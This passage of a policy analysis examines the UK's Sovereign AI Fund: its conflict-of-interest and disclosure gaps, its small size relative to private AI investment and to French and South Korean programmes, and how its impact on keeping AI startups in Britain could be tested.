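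MPs have raised the same concerns about another public body, the research agency ARIA. Matt Clifford, whose action plan proposed the unit, was to stay on as ARIA's chair while taking a senior job at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the government what would stop valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic, and whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal to solve. In a follow-up letter, it asked for details of the recusal arrangement.

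The government has been reluctant to publish this kind of information before. When Clifford was an AI adviser, DSIT refused to release a full list of his financial interests. Democracy for Sale later obtained the list through a freedom of information request and reported in *Revealed* that it covered nearly 500 technology companies.

DSIT has been more open about other people. It published a page on Lord Willetts, the chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office, that listed his directorships and the steps he had agreed to take. The page included his role at a firm that invests in synthetic biology and showed that another of his companies had received public money from the department or its agencies. ARIA (2026) publishes a register covering its board and programme directors, even though Parliament exempted it from freedom of information law. The programme directors choose research to fund,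 so their jobs are quite similar to those of the fund's investors.

### What the fund publishes and what it keeps secret

When the fund announces that it has bought shares in a company, it names the company, and the total size of the funding round is often public. It does not publish what it paid, its rights as a shareholder or the companies it turned down. It may also own shares it has not announced. The UK government says the fund does not comment on the size of its investments because, as at most venture capital funds, this information is commercially sensitive.

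Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the fund named the startups it had rejected, other investors might avoid them. A founder who knew that the fund had paid a high price for shares in a similar company could use that in negotiations. But disclosing how much the government invested is different from disclosing the price it paid per share. Once a company has announced, as Agon did, that it raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, competitors learn little more from hearing that £5 million of that money came from the government.

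Taxpayers receive far less information than the limited partners in a private fund, to whom Boardwave compared them. A private fund may tell the public nothing, but it usually sends its limited partners a quarterly report on what it paid for each company and what it estimates the shares are now worth. Limited partners also get audited accounts each year and often have a committee that reviews the managers' conflicts of interest.

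| | Sovereign AI Fund, to the public | British Business Bank, to the public | Typical private fund, to its limited partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid for each company | No | For some direct investments | Yes |
| Total invested in companies | Not so far | Yes | Yes |
| Return on investments | Not so far | Yes, for the bank as a whole | Yes |
| Who makes the decisions | Only the chair of the committee | Board and its committees | The partners, by name |
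| Managers' conflicts of interest | A general promise to stand aside | Depends on the person's role | Usually to a committee of investors |

The British Business Bank has shown that a public investor can publish more without driving companies away. It disclosed its $20 million investment in Ineffable Intelligence, and it publishes running totals of its investments. *British Business Bank boosts late-stage UK scale-up funding* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that by June the Bank had invested more than £600 million directly in over 50 companies, up from £290 million the previous October. The Bank's 2023–24 annual report also explains how it calculates its return and what it pays its directors. The Sovereign AI Fund is much newer, so it has had less time to produce such figures.

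Freedom of information requests are unlikely to fill the gaps. A public body can refuse to release information that would harm someone's commercial interests if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputed requests, has recently accepted this argument in similar cases. In December 2025 it let DSIT withhold material from ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment (ICO, 2025). A month later, the ICO's *National Wealth Fund* (2026) upheld that state investor's refusal to release anything about its partnership with an investment manager, although the fund's *Freedom of information* page promises information on its decisions. A tribunal also dismissed an appeal over a report on OneWeb connected with NSSIF, the national security fund through which BTI invests, in a judgment published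 by The National Archives.

Ministers will not disclose what the fund paid, but company filings may reveal it. A British company that issues new shares must tell Companies House within a month how many it issued and at what price. It must also update its list of shareholders at least once a year. If the first filing gives a price of £500 a share and the next list shows that BTI owns 16,000 of them, BTI probably paid £8 million. This method fails if another company holds the shares on BTI's behalf, or if the startup's parent is in Delaware. For many of the fund's companies, though, anyone can probably work out the amount from the filings within about a year.

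### Disclosures that would not harm deals

Since much of this information becomes public after a year, the fund could publish the amount of each investment 12 months after signing. By then the price would be of little use in negotiations, because an AI startup that is doing well has often raised more money at a new price. The fund could wait longer if a company was in the middle of raising money or had a genuine security reason, and publish how often it did so. In the meantime, the NAO and the Public Accounts Committee could see every figure in confidence, which would give Parliament roughly the same information a private fund gives its limited partners.

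The fund could publish some information without delay. When it announces a purchase, it could say whether a private investor set the price and whether anyone recused themselves from the decision. It could name the members of its investment committee now, and publish a register of interests for them and for Wise. The register could list companies and types of interest without amounts, which would protect people's privacy while letting founders and rival investors see the conflicts. For rejected companies, yearly totals by field and by reason would be enough to show whether the fund was considering startups from outside its staff's networks.

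For this to work, the fund would need to keep good records, including a short memo, written before it signs each deal, explaining why it is investing. Private venture firms commonly write one even for a fast deal, so it should add hours at most. The fund may already do this. If so, the NAO could compare the memos on CuspAI, OLIX and Fractile with the staff's declared interests long before anyone knows whether the investments have made money.

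## The objection that the fund is too small

The fund might not have enough money to change much, even if it chose every company well and published all its reasons. It usually invests up to £10 million, while AI companies now raise hundreds of millions of pounds in one round. KPMG, the accounting firm, found that investors were putting billions into a small number of AI rounds, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). At the unit's launch, CIO's *UK wants to build sovereign AI* (2026) calculated that the unit's £500 million equalled 0.08% of OpenAI's valuation and would buy about 5% of the French AI company Mistral.

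Many critics think British AI companies are held back mainly by shortages of electricity, data centres and large customers, and a fund that buys shares supplies none of these. This is a better version of the objection than the comparison with OpenAI, which is not very useful because the fund is not trying to build a rival.

### The £20 billion letter

In September 2026 a group of executives asked the Prime Minister and Narayan for at least £20 billion over five years. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported for ITPro that the signatories included:

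- Cosine, the AI company
- BT and Telefónica Tech, which provide telecoms and IT services
- Leonardo, a defence manufacturer
- HPE, which makes computers
- PA Consulting, Kainos and Sopra Steria, which advise organisations or build IT systems for them.

The money would pay for computing, power, data centres and networks for the government, the armed forces, universities and important industries. The signatories also wanted support for British AI models, changes to planning and energy policy, and a faster way for the government to buy AI in urgent cases. According to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026), they asked the government to publish a plan within 90 days, by about the end of December, and to agree a ten-year strategy with other parties.

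The £20 billion request is 40 times the unit's launch budget, but the government might not spend all of it. The total includes purchasing guarantees, which could cover services the government would have bought anyway, and co-investment, which may include private money.

Some signatories would benefit directly. The unit had already given supercomputer time to Cosine, which coordinated the letter. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech are helping Cosine to design its new model, according to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026). HPE built Isambard-AI and could bid for more such work. Five of the eight named signatories have foreign owners: Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, Sopra Steria, HPE and PA Consulting. They presumably care more about where the computers are and who operates them than about who owns the supplier.

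Advisers with less to gain have made similar arguments. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, wrote to Narayan in July that Britain risked becoming "a high-value AI customer" (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming ‘high-value AI customer’*). The council wanted the government to decide where Britain needs its own technology and where it can depend on others, and to test British models in healthcare and national security.

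ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, complains that British research is growing "without a domestic demand base" while public bodies buy AI from abroad. In a summary of that work, the Bennett School (2025) recommended making the government an "anchor customer", meaning a large buyer that a young company can rely on.

Suppose the NHS agreed to pay a startup £5 million a year for five years, and investors valued the startup at ten times its yearly sales. The contract would add £50 million to the company's value, and the NHS would get a working system for £25 million. If the fund instead bought £5 million of shares, the company would have the money but still need a customer. The unit's own contracts pay only for trials.

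### Power and data centres

The fund could not pay for much infrastructure even if it stopped buying shares. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the cloud company Nebius committed roughly £1.7 billion to increase its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. That is at least £26 million per added megawatt, since Nebius already had some of that capacity. At that price, the £278 million the fund probably has for shares would buy less than 11 megawatts, and £20 billion would buy up to about 765.

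The government pays for infrastructure separately from the fund. In June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, within a computing strategy that includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). Critics who think Britain has too few data centres are objecting to the size of these infrastructure budgets. Their objection applies to the fund only if they think its money should go to infrastructure too.

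Computer Weekly described high power costs for data centres as an obstacle to Britain's AI plans. These costs matter a lot to a company that runs data centres, but less to a startup that rents chips. In 2023, British industrial users paid about 26p per kilowatt-hour, roughly four times the American price. If a GPU and its cooling use about one kilowatt, a million GPU hours would use £260,000 of electricity in Britain and about £65,000 in America. The £195,000 difference is 6.5% to 13% of the value of the computing time, which is £1.5 million to £3 million.

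A startup can also keep its researchers in London and rent chips in Norway or Texas. This does not work for a defence contractor that must keep its data in Britain, or for a company that cannot find enough chips anywhere. The unit received requests for more than 67 million GPU hours in its first few months, which shows that many companies want more computing than they can afford, although some would have asked for less if the time had not been free.

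### The fund compared with private investment

The British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that smaller British AI companies raised £5.4 billion by selling shares in 2025. The fund has about £70 million a year to buy shares, which would have been 1.3% of that total.

The market has since grown quickly. British AI companies raised a record £4.6 billion between April and June 2026, according to Investment Week's *UK AI investment hits record £4.6bn in ‘landmark’ Q2* (2026). The fund would supply an average of about £17 million every three months, or 0.4% of that total. Even if it had £560 million for shares, the highest plausible figure, its quarterly average would be less than 1% of the total.

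Some of the private money also pays for infrastructure. Disrupts' *UK AI funding hits $15.4B in nine months* names Nscale, which builds data centres, as leading this year's increase. The fund's share would be somewhat higher than 0.4% if the total included only money going to companies that develop AI.

British money is scarcest in large funding rounds. Young (2026) reported in *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party* that British startups of all kinds raised a record $17 billion in the first half of 2026, but British investors took part in only 16% of the large rounds. The fund can do little about this. The seven rounds of known size that it has joined raised about £3.6 billion in total. Providing a fifth of that would have cost the fund £720 million, more than two and a half times its probable budget for shares.

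Britain also invests less venture capital than the United States relative to the size of its economy. The British Business Bank put the average for 2023 to 2025 at 0.60% of national output in Britain and 0.79% in America. In an economy of about £3 trillion, closing that gap would take roughly £5.7 billion a year, 80 times what the fund can spend on shares. But the Bank warned that a few very large American deals had inflated the difference. The gap was 32% for 2023 to 2025 but only 7% for 2022 to 2024, so it may reflect an American AI boom more than a long-standing shortage of venture capital in Britain.

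### State investors in South Korea and France

South Korea and France have much larger programmes, though neither matches the Sovereign AI Fund exactly. South Korea launched a National Growth Fund in December 2025 that is to provide 150 trillion won over five years. Most of this is for loans, infrastructure and private investment funds, and only 15 trillion won is for buying shares in companies directly. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, announced in February 2025 that it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. That total appears to mix share purchases with other kinds of finance.

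| Programme | What it pays for | Approximate average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | Shares in AI companies | £70m |
| British Business Bank, direct investments | Shares in companies in any field | £400m |
| South Korea's National Growth Fund, direct investments | Shares in AI, chip and other strategic companies | £1.5bn |
| Bpifrance's AI plan | Several kinds of finance for AI | Up to £1.7bn |

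South Korea plans to spend a fifth of its whole fund on AI. If the same proportion applies to direct share purchases, it will buy about £300 million of shares in AI companies a year, more than four times as much as the Sovereign AI Fund.

But the British Business Bank also buys shares in AI companies. If 44% of its direct investment goes to AI, the same as AI's share of all investment in smaller British companies in 2025, that adds £176 million a year and brings the British total to about £246 million. That is not far below South Korea's total, but the British economy is about twice the size, so South Korea would still be spending more than twice as much relative to its economy.

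The French figure is harder to compare because it covers more than share purchases. The British Business Bank plans to provide £13 billion over five years, or £2.6 billion a year, according to its *AI dominates UK smaller business equity market with record investment share*. That is more than Bpifrance's yearly figure for AI, but the Bank has to spread it across every industry.

### How many companies the fund can support

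The number of first investments the fund could make depends on their size and on how much it keeps for later rounds. The table shows this number for three budgets. The last two columns assume that the fund keeps half of its budget for later rounds.

| Money for shares | £5m each, nothing held back | £10m each, nothing held back | £5m each, half held back | £10m each, half held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
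| £218m (probable amount at launch) | 43 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| £278m (probable amount in December 2026) | 55 | 27 | 27 | 13 |
| £560m (if none of it goes on grants or contracts) | 112 | 56 | 56 | 28 |

The fund is moving at about the pace needed to reach the 40 to 50 companies that James Wise expected. It announced nine purchases in less than eight months, and at that rate it would announce more than 50 over four years.

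If the fund held back half of the £278 million, it would have £139 million for later rounds. Keeping a 5% stake in a company that sells £500 million of new shares would cost £25 million. The fund could do this for five companies and have £14 million left for all the others. It therefore has to choose between backing many companies once and continuing to invest in a few as they grow.

### When a small early cheque can matter

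In its May essay, Sovereign AI accepted that Britain would not succeed by "outspending larger economies". It planned to invest early, "where our backing can have an outsized impact", and to focus on fields where British companies could win.

Some evidence suggests that early-stage companies need the money more. The Bank found that the number of seed deals in Britain fell by 27% in 2025 and seed companies took longer to raise money, while investment in growth-stage companies rose by 10%. In the first three months of 2026, investment in smaller businesses fell by 43%, but three huge deals pushed up the total for companies of all sizes. These figures weaken Travers Smith's view that Britain has enough seed money, but they cover every industry, and AI startups probably found it easier to raise money than most.

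A £5 million investment can pay for a lot at this stage. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the company could employ ten for two years and have £2 million left, enough to rent 670,000 to 1.3 million GPU hours. With those resources, it could produce a working prototype of a specialised model, such as one that predicts how a drug behaves. The investment would not pay for training a general model to compete with the leading American ones, or for putting an advanced chip into production.

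An investment of £5 million would make a difference to a company like Cosine, which had raised only $8 million, or about £6 million, by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. A £5 million share purchase would have increased its total funding by more than 80%. The supercomputer time it received was worth perhaps £750,000 to £1.5 million, between an eighth and a quarter of the total it had raised.

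In Fractile's £500 million round, by contrast, £10 million would have been at most 2% of the money. The argument for early investment is sound, but the fund has not followed it consistently. Every £10 million it spends on a late round could have paid for two seed investments.

The promise to concentrate on a few fields is also less convincing than it sounds, because the fund now has six priorities. If it backs 27 companies and spreads them evenly, each field will get four or five. If half of those failed, two or three would survive. A fund that wanted Britain to become indispensable in chip design, for example, might do better to put a third of its money there and drop two of the other fields.

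### What would settle the question

Supporters expect the fund's early backing to prepare companies for larger rounds and connect them with British investors, while critics expect the money for those rounds to come from abroad regardless. To help test these expectations, the government could record how much of the money came from private investors based in Britain whenever a portfolio company raises more than, say, £50 million. It should leave out its own investments, which would inflate the British share.

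British pension funds could change the result more than the Unit's fund can. Under the Mansion House Accord of 2025, 17 pension providers aim to put 5% of their main workplace funds into British private assets by 2030, a sum the government expected to be about £25 billion. If 2% of that went to growing AI companies, they would receive £500 million, nearly twice the Unit's probable budget for shares. The government would then have to separate the effect of its early investments from that of the pension money.

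It is also unclear why companies leave. Founders may give whichever reason suits the audience, so their decisions are better evidence than their survey answers. If a company moves its headquarters to California soon after an American investor leads its funding round, capital was probably the reason. If its researchers stay in London but it trains its models in Texas, Britain has kept the company but is short of affordable computing. A company that moves its sales staff first is probably following its customers.

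A more direct test would be to compare the startups that applied for the unit's supercomputer time. If those that narrowly missed out are more likely to leave Britain than those that narrowly succeeded, a lack of computing is driving some of them away, and there is a good case for spending the next £60 million on chips and power. If both groups leave at the same rate but companies with British growth investors tend to stay, the government should put more into large funding rounds, probably through the British Business Bank.
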